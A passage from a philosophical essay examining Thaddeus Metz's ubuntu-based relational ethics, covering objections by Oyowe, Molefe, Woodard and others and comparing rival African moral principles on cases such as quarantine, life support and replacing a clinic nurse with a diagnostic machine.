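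Quarantine can involve the same physical acts. Metz imagines a person with an incurable, fatal and easily transmitted disease who refuses to isolate herself. The rule permits the authorities to confine her because her refusal shows grave indifference to other people's lives, confinement is the only way to protect them, and losing her liberty is no worse than the harm she would inflict on them.

Defensive force works the same way. If a gunman is about to shoot someone and only a bullet will stop him, the police do not degrade his capacity for friendliness by firing. But Metz thinks South African law goes too far. In *S v Walters* (2002), the Constitutional Court held that police may ordinarily use deadly force in two situations. In one, the suspect threatens violence to the arresting officer or others. In the other, officers reasonably suspect that he has already committed a crime involving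 actual or threatened serious bodily harm, and they have no other reasonable way to arrest him, then or later.

Metz accepts the first ground and rejects the second. He says that bringing a man to trial is a real benefit, but not one proportionate to the use of deadly force. Killing the suspect also prevents the trial. If the man might kill again, the first ground already permits deadly force when the danger is serious and nothing else can avert it. The rule has substance, whatever its faults, because it gives a definite answer to a live legal question, and that answer differs from a unanimous court's.

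The rule also forbids executing a murderer who is safely in prison, because his execution would protect nobody from him. This holds even if the execution would deter other people from murder, since it would then counteract their unfriendliness and not his. The same reasoning counts against adding years to a prison sentence purely as a warning to others, which many courts do, and some readers will think that it rules out too much.

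### The blameless carrier

Now suppose the carrier has done nothing wrong. A woman with the same disease steps off a boat. She feels well and does not know she is ill, and nobody at the harbour speaks her language. She is walking towards a crowd, and the only way to stop her is to lock her in the customs shed. An interpreter will take three weeks to arrive.

Once he does, the problem mostly goes away, so the difficulty lies mainly in the three weeks before then. If she understands the danger and agrees to isolate herself, nobody has to force her. If she refuses, Metz's rule allows the authorities to confine her.

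Read literally, the rule clearly requires the harbour officers to let the woman go. Coercion is Metz's own example of unfriendly behaviour, locking her in a shed for three weeks is a substantial amount of it, and she has shown no unfriendliness for anyone to counteract. But a number of people will die if the officers release her, so it is very hard to believe that they must do so.

Metz doesn't seem to believe it either. Earlier in the article, he writes that locking up an innocent person to protect others from a virulent disease "might not degrade human dignity". He distinguishes quarantine from kidnapping by its purpose there, but by the carrier's refusal to isolate herself when he states his rule. Both explanations permit the authorities to confine someone who refuses, but they give different answers about the woman at the harbour.

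Metz could repair the rule by counting anyone who endangers others as unfriendly, whatever they know or intend. But in *African Values and Human Rights as Two Sides of the Same Coin*, Metz (2014) says the exception applies, roughly, to guilty people, which would exclude someone who endangers others innocently.

A more promising repair is to deny that the officers are being unfriendly. If she knew the facts and cared about other people, she would want to stay away from the crowd. By locking the door gently, bringing her good food and sending for the interpreter, the officers help her do what she would choose. This fits Metz's idea of identity quite well, since it treats her as a partner in a shared aim. But the doctor can similarly say that a truly friendly patient would want to give up her organs for the other three, so Metz would need to limit when imagined consent counts.

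Metz could instead appeal to competing rights. He says that only a stronger right can outweigh an innocent person's right against interference, and the crowd's right to life looks stronger than the carrier's right to walk about. But the three patients have a right to life too. To protect the donor and still confine the carrier, Metz needs to distinguish stopping a person who endangers others from using a person as a resource for them. Many philosophers accept some such distinction, and it is plausible, but it doesn't follow from identity and solidarity.

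So the rule as written gives a definite answer here, but it is probably the wrong one. Reaching the answer most people would want requires a further rule, which Metz doesn't supply.

### Oyowe's objection

In *Strange Bedfellows*, Oyowe (2013) argues that the organ case and the quarantine involve the same conflict between individual freedom and communal harmony. Metz prioritises freedom in the organ case but harmony in the quarantine, and Oyowe asks what justifies the difference.

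He sees three options for Metz, each with a problem. If freedom always outranks harmony, then harmony is only a secondary aim and the theory is liberalism under another name. If harmony always outranks freedom, the theory can't protect rights. For example, a community that abhors homosexuality could silence a gay member for the sake of peace. If the two values are equal, the theory gives no guidance when they conflict, unless Metz adds a higher value to decide between them, and that value might not be communal.

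Oyowe also thinks that the appeal to capacity seems to make the theory start from separate individuals who then choose to associate, since a person can have a capacity for community before she joins one. Metz even writes that part of what makes friendship valuable is that people come together "of their own accord". To Oyowe, this suggests that the capacity for free choice is what really confers dignity. He finds it odd that a theory that begins by placing value in relationships ends by placing dignity in something individuals have on their own.

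In his 2014 article, Metz replies that he has only one value, the dignity of people who are capable of communal relationship, so he has no second value to balance against it. This dignity calls for respect. Part of being friendly to someone is coordinating with her instead of subordinating her, so leaving her free is already a way of respecting her capacity for friendship. Metz considers a gay man whom the state might imprison for having sex. Locking him in a small cage for decades would be extremely unfriendly and would stunt his ability to be friendly, though he has not been unfriendly to anyone. So Metz does not need to weigh the man's freedom against the neighbours' peace of mind.

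Metz answers the charge that he imagines people outside society by saying that nobody could develop the capacity without a family and a society to raise them. He adds that no serious liberal has denied this, so it can't be what separates communitarians from liberals.

Metz's reply is a good answer to the charge of incoherence. A theory with one basic value can protect freedom in one case and restrict it in another, provided that the same reason explains both. Here it restricts the carrier who refuses to isolate but not the donor, because only the carrier has misused the capacity for friendliness. But the passage Oyowe quotes is about an innocent carrier, a case Metz's reply does not address. Oyowe is right that the decision in that case has to rest on something else.

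The charge of drifting towards liberalism is only partly fair. Metz acknowledges in the 2022 book that he draws on Kantian ideas about rights and respect, but he values more than the capacity to choose. *A Relational Theory of Dignity and Human Rights* (Metz 2024) also bases dignity on our ability to receive care from others, a form of dependence that most autonomy-based theories leave out.

The difference affects what people can claim. Metz recalls an elderly woman at a public meeting on ubuntu who said that, for her, the problem with being poor was that she couldn't give anything away. A liberal can object that poverty limits her choices, but Metz can object that it keeps her from helping people, which is closer to her own complaint.

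Metz also gives three reasons for calling his theory communitarian. The capacity he values refers essentially to other people, the theory draws on African beliefs and practices, and philosophers already give the name to similar views such as Gyekye's. The first reason is substantive, but the other two mostly defend the label. Oyowe could accept both and still say that relationships are no longer the theory's foundation.

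Carman (2024), in *Disruptive Emotions and Affective Injustice Within an African-Inspired Relational Ethics*, objects to the 2022 version of the theory. She had previously argued that the theory allows for justified anger, because getting angry with a wrongdoer can be a way of taking his capacity for friendliness seriously. She now thinks this success is superficial, because the appeal to capacity that allows for anger also displaces harmony as the primary value.

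Whether that is a loss depends on what we want from the theory. The donor is safe only if her claim doesn't depend on how much harmony her death would bring, so protecting her required some retreat from harmony. Metz still needs to explain why the capacity matters so much. Woodard points out that we usually value a capacity because of what people can do with it. If the capacity for communal relationship gets its value from the relationships, then the relationships are basic after all, and it is less obvious why we should not sacrifice one person's capacity for the sake of several other people's friendships.

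If the capacity to identify with others and show solidarity has value independently of the relationships it makes possible, Metz has trouble with bad relationships. Woodard imagines someone who uses this capacity to keep up a relationship that makes everyone in it miserable. Presumably nobody has a duty to help with that. The natural explanation is that the relationship is bad, but then our duties depend on the value of relationships again, and Metz based them on the capacity partly to avoid that.

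## Whose relationships come first when they conflict?

If dignity comes from the capacity for communal relationship, a mother's own child and a neighbor's child will one day have it equally, so the 2022 formula on its own gives her no reason to feed her own child first. Metz gives a separate reason. He thinks we owe respect to everyone who can relate communally, and something extra to those we have already related to in that way.

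In *An African theory of good leadership*, Metz (2018) states the extra duty as a rule: other things being equal, the stronger and longer one's communal ties with someone, the greater one's obligation to help them. This rule fits the change from promoting communal relationships to honouring them. Someone who only promoted them would drop an old friend whenever she could use the time to create slightly more friendship among strangers, but Metz holds that someone who honours them gives some priority to the relationships she already has.

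### From blood to shared history

Metz offers the rule as a reconstruction of the traditional practice of helping blood relatives first. It gives most of the same results, because most people have their longest and closest ties with family, but it bases priority on the history of the relationship instead of on blood. A woman's adopted daughter therefore comes ahead of a half-brother she has never met, and so does the neighbour who has brought her meals for twenty years.

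For some thinkers, the clan determines what matters morally as well as who gets help first. In *Community in African Moral-Political Philosophy*, Metz (2024) describes one view on which only the clan, stretching across generations, ultimately matters, and another on which individuals have dignity because they belong to a clan. He objects that if people have moral status because they belong to my clan, then outsiders have none in relation to me. Gyekye, by contrast, held that Africans traditionally live in clans and lineages but still regard all human beings as one family. Metz's combination of duties can accommodate both clan ties and this wider human family.

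Metz argues that shared history gives us stronger reason to help some people than others ("communion encumbers"), and he starts with the example of one's own children. He says Western moral theories offer two main reasons to help someone in particular: the person is among the worst off, or we have taken on an obligation, for instance by making a promise. But most of his readers' children are not badly off, and few parents promised to look after their own children instead of other people's. He thinks the natural explanation for putting them first is that parents have shared a life with their children and cared for them over many years.

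This works better for a ten-year-old than for a newborn. A father holding his daughter for the first time has almost no history with her, yet few people think his duty to her starts small and grows. Metz could count the months of waiting and preparation, but newborns' moral status raises another problem. In *Relational Moral Philosophy Needs Relational Moral Psychology*, Calcott and Earp point out that newborns have only partial moral status in the 2022 book, because they can't yet identify with anyone or show solidarity. In a discussion of animals in his 2025 reply to critics, Metz says it would be wrong to sacrifice the urgent interests of a being with full moral status for those of a being with partial status. Taken literally, this seems to imply that the father should carry an adult stranger out of a burning house before his own baby, unless a tie one day old can outweigh the difference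 in status.

### Cigarettes for strangers, shoes for a son

In 2018 Metz said only that strangers' urgent needs deserve consideration and that we must weigh them against the interests of people close to us. He was more specific in his 2025 reply because Edwin Etieyibo had challenged him with two cases.

Etieyibo considers a firm that makes cigarettes. If we owe more to people close to us, he asks, why shouldn't the firm sell cigarettes that only distant strangers smoke, when the sales bring substantial revenue to the firm and its community? His own view avoids the problem by requiring the firm to meet the most urgent interests, whoever has them.

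Metz answers that innocent strangers, like anyone else, normally have a right not to be treated in a very unfriendly way. A firm that exploits people's addiction to sell them something likely to give them a fatal disease subordinates them, harms them and shows indifference to their good, however far away they live.

Metz applies this to a firm that sacrifices strangers' urgent interests to the trivial interests of wealthy shareholders, which is an easier case than the one Etieyibo described. If the town spends its share of the revenue on a clinic, the right should still hold, since Metz says it holds even when violating it would produce good results. Partiality then doesn't affect the answer, because the firm may not sell cigarettes to its neighbours either.

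What counts as exploiting an addiction is less clear. A regular smoker is addicted, but an adult who reads the warning and buys a first packet is not. In the leadership article, Metz denies that people's free choice of bad things is a sufficient reason to sell those things. He says a good leader who took over a cigarette firm would make a concerted effort to shift production to something harmless. A right would seem to require more than that. If every sale to an addict violates the addict's right, the leader should stop selling cigarettes immediately instead of continuing until the factory has been refitted.

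The family case is about helping, not harming. A parent can either send a stranger abroad a textbook or a farming tool needed for subsistence, or give a son a toy or new shoes. Etieyibo thinks the stranger's need is plainly more pressing, so the parent should meet it. Metz replies that much depends on details, such as whether the son has enough other toys, or whether his old shoes are worn through or so scruffy that they draw attention at social functions. He argues that anyone who finds these details relevant implicitly believes that degree of need isn't all that matters.

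Asking whether the boy's shoes have holes doesn't support partiality, because it is a way of asking how much he needs new ones, and Etieyibo would ask that too. For that, Metz needs a case where the son's need is clearly smaller but the parent may still meet it first. Such cases probably exist. Most people would let a parent replace worn-out shoes before buying a textbook for a student the family has never met, even if the student needed the book more. Etieyibo mentions the textbook and the farming tool together, but the tool is more urgent if the stranger's family will go hungry without it, and fewer people would let the parent buy the shoes first in that case.

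Taken together, Metz's answers give a rough ordering:

- The rights of innocent strangers limit what anyone may do for intimates.
- Within those limits, the moderate interests of intimates may come before the urgent interests of strangers.
- The trivial interests of intimates may not.

On the middle item, Metz says that one "can have sufficient moral reason" to put an intimate's moderate interests first, not that one always does. He concludes that a firm, like a parent, should treat its long and strong ties as one factor among others. His principle therefore offers guidance in the case of the shoes and the farming tool but doesn't settle it.

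### How close is close?

The rule about stronger and longer ties ranks two people clearly when one tie is both stronger and longer, but not when one is stronger and the other is longer. Suppose a woman has one free Saturday, and two people need help moving house. One is a school friend she has known for thirty years and sees every Christmas. The other is a flatmate of eight months who nursed her through pneumonia. To choose between them by the rule, she would need to know how to weigh the strength of a tie against its length, which the rule doesn't specify.

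The strength of a relationship is hard to measure even on its own, because it combines identity and solidarity. She may run a shop with a brother who is indifferent to her welfare, and have a friend who cares about her deeply but shares none of her projects. Metz remarked that solidarity would "usually" win, but he was comparing the value of the two in general, so she can't use his remark to compare her brother with her friend.

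The rule also leaves unclear when a tie lapses. Metz says that a firm has some moral reason to keep buying from a long-standing supplier even if a new one is slightly cheaper, but that this reason may disappear if the old supplier has become exploitative or neglectful. That covers ties in which one side has behaved badly, but most ties end because people drift apart. Two brothers who stopped writing to each other twenty years ago, through nobody's fault, have a long history but almost no relationship. If one of them needs a loan, the rule could support either answer about whether their tie still counts.

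Metz doesn't define "moderate" either, and this matters because there will always be strangers with urgent needs. A parent who may buy the son's shoes this month may buy football boots next month and pay for a school trip the month after. Each choice fits the ordering, but a lifetime of such choices could leave strangers with nothing. Metz presumably doesn't want that, since he insists that strangers matter for their own sake. But his ordering compares one intimate with one stranger on one occasion, so it doesn't limit how much the parent may spend on the son in total, or settle whether one boy's shoes come before the needs of a hundred strangers.

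Elsewhere in the 2025 reply, Metz admits that he has no algorithm for balancing the claims of animals and ecosystems. He doesn't seem to have one for conflicts between relationships either. A parent can manage without one because she knows her son and can notice when she is making excuses. The makers of a home robot that has to choose between a mother and a visitor would have to decide in advance how it should choose, perhaps with numerical weights.

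### Molefe's drowning daughter

Molefe (2017), in *Relational Ethics and Partiality*, objects to basing partiality on relationships at all. He imagines finding two people drowning in a river, one of them his daughter, when he can save only one. He may save her first, but he thinks his reason should be about her and the danger she is in. A father who dived in because the parent-child relationship was valuable would seem to care more about the role she fills than about her.

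Molefe calls this the focus problem and notes that Metz had made a similar objection to self-realization. Molefe adds that under Metz's principle a right act needs both identity and solidarity. If a stranger rescues the girl, identity is missing because they share no "we", so the rescue would not be fully right, even though what matters is surely that somebody saves her.

Molefe was criticising the 2007 essay and the articles that developed it. The 2022 formula answers the point about the stranger by basing our duties on individuals. A stranger who rescues the girl respects her as someone capable of communal relationship, even if the two have no history together.

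But in the father's case, both people in the river have the capacity, so that can't determine whom he should save, and Metz has to appeal to shared history after all. Still, the objection is much weaker by this point. What justifies the father's choice need not be what he is thinking about. He can swim out thinking only of his daughter, while the years they have spent together explain why he may go to her first. Her welfare can't explain that, because the other person's welfare is equally at stake. Molefe's own suggestion doesn't help. He says that a plausible account of why I care about my relationships will mention that they are mine, or good for me, which shifts attention from the daughter to her father.

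### Room for one's own projects

Molefe's other objection is harder to answer. Suppose he has saved enough money to pay either for a friend's first degree or for his own doctorate, which he needs to pursue his life's project of becoming a philosopher. Paying for the friend shows both identity and solidarity, while paying his own fees seems to show neither. He could say that a doctorate would bring him into a community of philosophers, but Metz gives existing relationships priority over possible ones, so the friend's degree would still come first.

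Molefe argues that, by the same reasoning, the principle would prescribe marriage to a man who would lead a more fulfilling life as a bachelor, and would give no weight to art that the artist never shows to anyone. If the theory did give weight to projects like these, he thinks it would do so for the wrong reason, which is that they ultimately contribute to relationships with other people.

The 2022 formula helps a little, since it does not require maximizing friendliness. But the positive duties Woodard finds in the book all concern relationships with other people, and none gives anyone a reason to finish a thesis.

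Metz concedes some of this in his 2025 reply to Qingjuan Sun, who compares his theory with Confucianism and thinks it tends to deprive people of the right to be alone. He agrees that his view implies, roughly, a duty to come closer to others. He answers, among other things, that a hermit may have a right to do wrong, so it would be impermissible to force her back into society. This would protect Molefe's artist from her neighbours, but she would still be acting wrongly, and Molefe's point was that she might not be.

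Metz's other answer is that she may owe something to herself. In *Duties to Oneself in the Light of African Values*, Metz (2025) lists twenty duties that people who believe in duties to oneself would find hard to deny. They include not being a workaholic, sustaining one's health, leaving an abusive relationship and letting other people help. He proposes that they all involve friendliness towards oneself. Someone identifies with herself when she can rely on herself and doesn't undermine her own ends the way addicts and impulsive people do. She shows solidarity with herself when she meets her own needs out of self-compassion, which people who hate themselves or neglect their health fail to do.

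Two duties on the list, to avoid people who humiliate you and to challenge exploitative treatment, don't fit this neatly. Metz therefore suggests that the basic duty is to respect oneself as a being with dignity, capable of harmony with others and with oneself. This version also has the advantage of allowing some guilt. A duty always to be kind to oneself would seem to forbid guilt unless it did some good later, but a person who respects herself can feel bad simply because she has treated someone badly.

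All this extends the original idea by analogy, because identity as Metz first defined it requires members of a group to include one another in their "we", which one person can't do alone. He also says he could find no African philosophical literature defending duties to oneself, so the theory adds to the tradition while drawing on its ideas.

Still, it gives Molefe much of what he asked for. Metz gives the example of a graduate student who feels guilty about neglecting her doctoral thesis, mainly because she has let down herself rather than her supervisor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* likewise counts pursuing one's dreams as a form of self-care. The student owes the work to herself for her own sake, whether or not it improves her relations with anyone, and this is the kind of reason Molefe wanted.

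But Molefe wanted people to be free, not obliged, to put their own projects first. If the student has a duty to herself, she may be wronging herself when she gladly gives up her doctorate to put a friend through college, whereas a mere permission to put herself first would not imply this. Metz distinguishes duties to oneself from such permissions and thinks that the duties probably come with the permissions.

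He also sets aside the question of how heavily duties to oneself weigh against other moral considerations. Molefe needs an answer to that question, because he now has one moral reason to spend the money on his own doctorate and another to spend it on his friend's degree, and he still doesn't know which is stronger.

### Kinds of relationship

So far, relationships have differed only in degree, and Calcott and Earp doubt that this is enough. They compare Metz's theory with research that the psychologist Margaret Clark and her colleagues began in the 1970s. Clark also uses the word "communal", for relationships in which people give benefits because the other person needs them, not to be repaid. These relationships vary in what she calls communal strength, which is how motivated a person is to respond to the other's needs. This is close to Metz's scale.

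Clark contrasts *communal* relationships with *exchange* relationships, in which people give a benefit and expect a comparable one back. In experiments published in 1979, Clark and Judson Mills found that people who wanted an exchange relationship liked someone more for returning a favour, while those who wanted a communal relationship liked the person less. Partners in an exchange also keep track of who has contributed what, while friends pay more attention to each other's needs.

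Calcott and Earp conclude that an exchange relationship has its own rules and is not just a weak communal one. Friendliness can break those rules. For example, most people don't want romantic advice or expensive presents from their plumber. This is hard to explain with a theory that prescribes friendliness towards everyone.

The difference also affects who comes first. Suppose a man owes his plumber for finished work, and his brother would like the same sum for a holiday. The brother's tie is longer and stronger, but the man should pay the plumber. Metz can agree, because he treats promises and other obligations we have taken on as reasons separate from closeness. But then the graded rule applies mainly to help beyond what we already owe, and what we already owe depends on the kind of relationship.

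The rule is less convincing in professional roles. According to Rhodes University's *How Ubuntu impacts legal ethics*, which discusses Metz's ideas, a lawyer's duty to support a client's ends grows as the bond between them grows. But a lawyer might have two hearings tomorrow, one for a client of ten years and one for a client she took on this morning. She may feel closer to the old client, but she has owed each of them a properly prepared case since she agreed to act for them.

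Psychological findings like Clark's describe what people expect and like. They can't settle what anyone owes, because people can expect the wrong things. They do bear on Metz's method, because he tests his theory against intuitions that he believes are widespread, and Calcott and Earp are right that researchers can check such beliefs. A useful study would test, for example, whether people distinguish friendship from exchange in the same way when the plumber is also a neighbour and belongs to the same burial society.

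Some apparent differences between kinds of relationship can be explained without a new theory. Calcott and Earp observe that we would blame a parent who forgot to pack a small child's lunch, but not a child who failed to pack the parent's. They explain this by the child's lesser ability and fewer resources, and Metz could give the same explanation.

A father's duty to his newborn daughter is harder to explain by shared history. It seems to be at full strength on the first day, before they have any history, simply because he is her father. But if parenthood counts apart from shared history, someone will ask why blood, clan or nationality should not. The philosopher Richard Arneson notes that people often affirm partiality towards extended kin, fellow clan members, neighbours and co-nationals, though it is controversial, or at least unclear, which relationships create such obligations. Metz's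 test of shared history avoids that dispute, but it can't account for the father's duty to his newborn.

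## What do rival principles of African ethics say?

A philosopher who took life as the basic value would have less trouble explaining why we owe the newborn care. In one traditional picture, life comes from God through a family's ancestors to its children, and a father owes his daughter care from her first day because he has passed that life on to her. Other African philosophers start from virtue or from human needs. In an overview of African ethics in Ukpokolo's collection, Metz says that philosophers have not yet settled which of these values is basic, or even which approach is the most African.

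### Vital force

Vital force is an invisible energy that, in some African worldviews, comes from God and runs through everything that exists. Rocks have the least, followed by plants, animals, living people and ancestors, and God has the most. The Belgian missionary Placide Tempels made the idea famous in his book *Bantu Philosophy*, which reported that Bantu people regard every illness, injustice and failure as a loss of vital force. Peter Kasenene, writing on ethics in African theology, made it the basis of a principle of right action, under which whatever increases life or vital force is right and whatever decreases it is wrong.

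Metz (2012), in *Developing African Political Philosophy*, collects similar statements by thinkers from Tanzania, Congo, Nigeria and Ghana. He also describes a secular version. African writers often explain vital force in terms of health, growth, creativity and courage, and its loss in terms of disease, lethargy or depression. Metz calls the first set of qualities "liveliness", which one can value without believing in an invisible energy. An ethic of liveliness might require us to produce as much of it as possible, to become as lively as we can ourselves (roughly the view of the South African philosopher Augustine Shutte), or to respect everyone who is capable of it.

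On the traditional view, human beings have a special dignity because they have more vital force than anything else in the visible world. Some southern African languages reflect this view. In *African personhood and applied ethics*, Molefe notes that the Zulu word for dignity, *isithunzi*, comes from the word for a shadow, and he traces the image to belief in a spiritual energy. He rejects the view because he thinks that evidence about what people believe can't justify its metaphysics, and that an ethic of life suits questions of life and death better than it suits the rest of morality.

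Against Metz, vitalists can explain why communal relationships matter. The Ghanaian Noah Dzobo and the Tanzanian Laurenti Magesa hold that living in community reliably strengthens life. If a village regularly left its members sick, frightened and exhausted, a vitalist would see no reason to hold it together for its own sake. The vitalist explanation of why killing is wrong also seems more direct. Vitalists can say that a murderer destroys a life, whereas Metz has to say that he disrespects the victim's capacity for friendliness.

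### Personhood

Another group of philosophers holds that the aim of morality is to become a person in the full sense. Shutte wrote that "our deepest moral obligation is to become more fully human." The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people attain personhood by carrying out the obligations that come with their place in the community, so small children have not yet attained it and some adults never do. Mogobe Ramose adds that someone must exist as a human being before others can confer personhood on them.

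Molefe adopts the self-realization principle, which Metz rejected. On this principle, an act is right insofar as it relates positively to others and thereby realizes oneself. Molefe accepts that this makes the theory egoistic. We each have a duty to perfect ourselves but no equal duty to perfect others, because nobody can form another person's intentions or supply her willpower. On this view, relationships are only a means to perfecting oneself. Menkiti called the community a "catalyst", and Molefe points out that a catalyst speeds up a reaction without becoming part of the product.

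If personhood is an achievement, people might seem to have unequal worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Akan Philosophy of the Person*, Wiredu thinks a full person has prospered economically and met her family responsibilities, and Gyekye objects that this conflicts with the natural equality of human beings. Like Metz, Molefe avoids the problem by basing dignity on a capacity, in his case for virtue, especially sympathy.

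Molefe also uses dignity to answer Metz's example of the patient who kills for a kidney. He says that the dignity of others limits what she may do. He adds that she needs only a satisfactory level of virtue, not the maximum, but this reply is weaker, since a patient who will die before reaching that level still has a reason to kill. His answer therefore depends mainly on dignity, and he admits in his preface that he has not resolved a possible tension between dignity and the pursuit of perfection.

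The best argument for starting from personhood rather than relationships comes from the way people talk. Gyekye reports in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *African Ethics* that native speakers of Akan, Ewe and Igbo say that someone has no character when they mean that he has no morals. Shona speakers often say *haana hunhu*, using their cognate of "ubuntu". The word at the centre of the debate therefore refers to a quality of an individual, which fits Gade's finding about the oldest written definitions. Metz can reply that nearly all the qualities in question, such as generosity and compassion, are ways of treating other people. That is true, but Molefe would expect it too if people can develop virtue only among other people.

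### The common good

For Gyekye, acts are right insofar as they promote the common good without degrading anyone. The common good consists of things that everyone needs to live a human life, such as peace, security, freedom, justice and respect, and not the sum of what individuals happen to want. Gyekye illustrates it with an Akan art motif of a two-headed crocodile with a single stomach, where whatever one head eats feeds both.

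This theory is demanding because Gyekye thinks we ought to do any act that would be morally good, so he rejects the idea that some good acts go "beyond the call of duty". It is less clear how well the theory protects individuals. Metz reads Gyekye as forbidding rights violations for the sake of general welfare. But Coetzee (2000), in *Metanationality, comprehensive democracy and left communitarian rights*, quotes passages in which Gyekye calls individual rights "not absolute, though important" and allows the common good to override them sometimes. Gyekye also leaves open what gives people dignity. Metz suggests that it might be a God-given spiritual nature or the capacity to make one's own decisions.

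Wiredu also starts from human interests, but he defines morality as harmonising them in a way that promotes "sympathetic impartiality" (Agada, 2023). Under this form of the golden rule, we should imagine ourselves in the other person's position before we act. He thinks human beings have value partly because each has an *ōkra*, a life principle that he describes as a speck of the divine substance. He considers the special claims of family important but places them outside morality in the strict sense, because that morality is impartial. In *A Critique of Kwasi Wiredu's Moral Theory*, Molefe objects that the golden rule seems unrelated to welfare, since I may treat you exactly as I would want you to treat me and still leave you worse off.

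Both philosophers can explain our duties to people with whom we have no relationship. Gyekye cites the Akan maxim that humanity has no boundary, which means that human fellowship has no edge like the one where a farmer's land meets his neighbour's. He also holds that people should help others because of their needs, not their rights. When a stranger collapses in the road, her need seems a better reason to stop than her capacity for communal relationship, since most of us would still stop if we learned that she had no such capacity.

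### Woodard's defence of the common good

In his 2022 book, Metz again objects that Gyekye's theory can't explain why some acts are wrong to some degree even when they do no harm. His examples now include tolerating great inequality, making money from selfish motives and failing to greet people.

Woodard draws on Metz's own account of communal relationships to reply that they give people company, help and a sense of belonging, and so are a powerful cause of well-being, whatever else they may be. He then suggests what philosophers call an indirect theory, in which we judge rules and shared practices by their results, and individual acts by whether they fit the good practices.

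Suppose I pass an elderly neighbour without greeting her and she doesn't notice. Metz says that my reason to greet her has something to do with respect, and isn't just that everyone would be happier if we all greeted one another. Woodard agrees that my reason is to take part in a practice of respect, but thinks welfare explains why the practice is worth having. He adds that if we discovered, however improbably, that the practice generally made people's lives worse, we might well reform it or give it up.

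Metz also objects that nobody in African philosophy has proposed an indirect theory of welfare. Woodard leaves that question to experts, but notes that Gyekye's Akan informants called patterns of behaviour good, as well as single deeds. In his encyclopedia entry, Gyekye similarly describes goods as deeds, habits and behaviour patterns that a society values for their effects on human welfare. This wording hints at an indirect theory, though Gyekye may have meant only that habits have consequences too.

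Woodard concludes that it isn't clear which theory explains Metz's judgements better, and he seems to be right. But the indirect theory has its own problems. When breaking a good rule would do more good than keeping it, someone who ultimately cares about welfare needs a reason to keep it. The theory is also harder to apply, because we have to know which practices would be best for a whole society.

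### An unconscious relative

Suppose a brain injury has left a woman permanently unconscious, and a ventilator keeps her alive. She left no instructions, and her family has to decide whether the doctors should withdraw the ventilator.

The religious version of vitality gives the plainest answer: the family must keep the ventilator running. In *African vital force and the permissibility of euthanasia* (2024), the philosopher Kirk Lougheed argues that on the usual readings of vital force, people must preserve life whatever the consequences. He was replying to the argument that euthanasia is permissible once a patient is too ill to develop her vital force by relating harmoniously with her community. He points out that relatives can still include her in their relationships and strengthen their own vital force by caring for her.

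Ancestors have more vital force than the living, so without the absolute duty to preserve life, the family might reason that letting the woman die would do her good, and that killing a healthy grandfather would do him good.

But this answer doesn't fit what many Africans seem to think. *Euthanasia in Africa*, a review of empirical studies, reports wide opposition to euthanasia, but also that people generally consider it humane to withdraw or withhold treatment when recovery is no longer possible. A secular vitalist can accept that view more easily. The woman has very little liveliness and will not regain any, so the decision depends mostly on whether caring for her strengthens her relatives or exhausts them.

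Molefe argues that euthanasia is permissible, roughly because it can keep people from losing the personhood they have achieved. He would presumably also allow the family to withdraw a ventilator. *Responding to Molefe's Anti-abortionism* (2025) argues that his view of euthanasia is inconsistent with his opposition to abortion, which he bases on the foetus's potential for dignity. His principle of right action does not settle what the family should do either, because it requires the woman's daughter to act as a sympathetic person would, but her mother no longer feels anything.

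In *Classic Pro‐Choice Thought Experiments and African Communitarianism*, Lougheed (2025) finds a similar difficulty when he applies Molefe's theory to a thought experiment by Judith Jarvis Thomson. You wake up to find that music lovers have kidnapped you and connected you to an unconscious violinist, who will die unless he can use your kidneys for nine months. Lougheed thinks that Molefe's theory would require you to stay connected, because unplugging the violinist would be unsympathetic. But connecting you without asking was also unsympathetic, and Lougheed acknowledges that it is hard to use a theory of virtue to choose between sympathy for one person and sympathy for another.

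On Gyekye's view, the decision depends on what the woman needs. If nothing can be good for her any more and other patients need the ventilator, the common good favours withdrawing it. But she presumably still has her dignity if it comes from God, while she has lost it if it lies in the capacity to make decisions. Wiredu's golden rule gives different answers to different people. A son who would want to be kept alive and a daughter who would not can each imagine being their mother and reach opposite conclusions.

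Under Metz's 2022 principle, much depends on whether the woman still has the capacity for communal relationship. Metz locates this capacity in a being's nature, so a drunk man keeps it even while he can't use it. Woodard tests the idea by imagining two beings whom we could benefit equally. Agent has a natural capacity to act but, by bad luck, can never use it. Patient has no such capacity. Metz's theory seems to imply that we should help Agent, and Woodard can't see why.

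If the unconscious woman is like Agent, she has full dignity. If the injury has destroyed her capacity, she can only be the object of other people's friendliness, and her interests count for less than theirs. Even full dignity would not settle the question, because respecting someone does not always mean prolonging her life. Metz needs further rules about when a capacity is gone and when continued life is a benefit.

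### A familiar nurse and a more accurate machine

Suppose that a village clinic can afford either a diagnostic machine or the nurse who has worked there for eighteen years. The nurse knows every family and sits with patients who are afraid. The machine would miss fewer serious illnesses than the nurse does, which would save several lives a year.

Vitalists should probably choose the machine. Religious vitalists put preserving life first. Secular vitalists have to weigh the lives saved against the loss of company and confidence, but several deaths a year would normally matter more.

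The principle of personhood gives the clinic's director less guidance. The nurse and her patients would lose many of their daily chances to practise sympathy. But a sympathetic director would not want patients to die of illnesses that the clinic could have caught. On Molefe's egoist view, the director is responsible first for her own character, and a person of good character could make either choice.

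Everyone needs accurate diagnosis, so Gyekye's theory favours the machine. But the common good is supposed to include everybody, and the nurse is about to lose her living. The director needs a rule about what she owes the nurse, perhaps that she must find the nurse other work before replacing her. Woodard's indirect version also raises the question of what would happen if every clinic made the same choice. One clinic might do better with a machine, but a country where every clinic used one might lose a practice of care on which people's welfare depends. The common good may therefore favour the nurse when we judge the general practice, even if it favours the machine in a single decision.

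Under Wiredu's golden rule, the director would imagine being the nurse, the lonely patient and the patient with an undetected tumour, but the rule gives her no way to rank their interests. Metz's principle gives some weight to the long ties between the nurse and her patients. It also requires solidarity, which favours the machine because dying of a missed tumour is much worse than dealing with an unfamiliar machine. If the machine were only slightly more accurate, the director might do better to keep the nurse, but Metz doesn't say how large the gain in accuracy must be to outweigh those ties.

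Most of the verdicts in this table are inferences from the principles, not rulings by the philosophers who hold them.

| Principle | Withdraw life support? | Replace the nurse? |
|---|---|---|
| Vital force (religious) | No. Follows directly if people must preserve life at all costs | Yes. Follows directly on the same reading |
| Liveliness (secular) | Probably. Needs a rule for weighing the effects on caregivers | Probably. Needs a rule for comparing health with company |
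| Personhood (Molefe) | Probably. Needs a rule about sympathy for someone who feels nothing | Unclear. Needs a rule for choosing between sympathies |
| Common good (Gyekye) | Probably. Needs a rule about what dignity rests on | Yes. Needs a rule about what the clinic owes the nurse |
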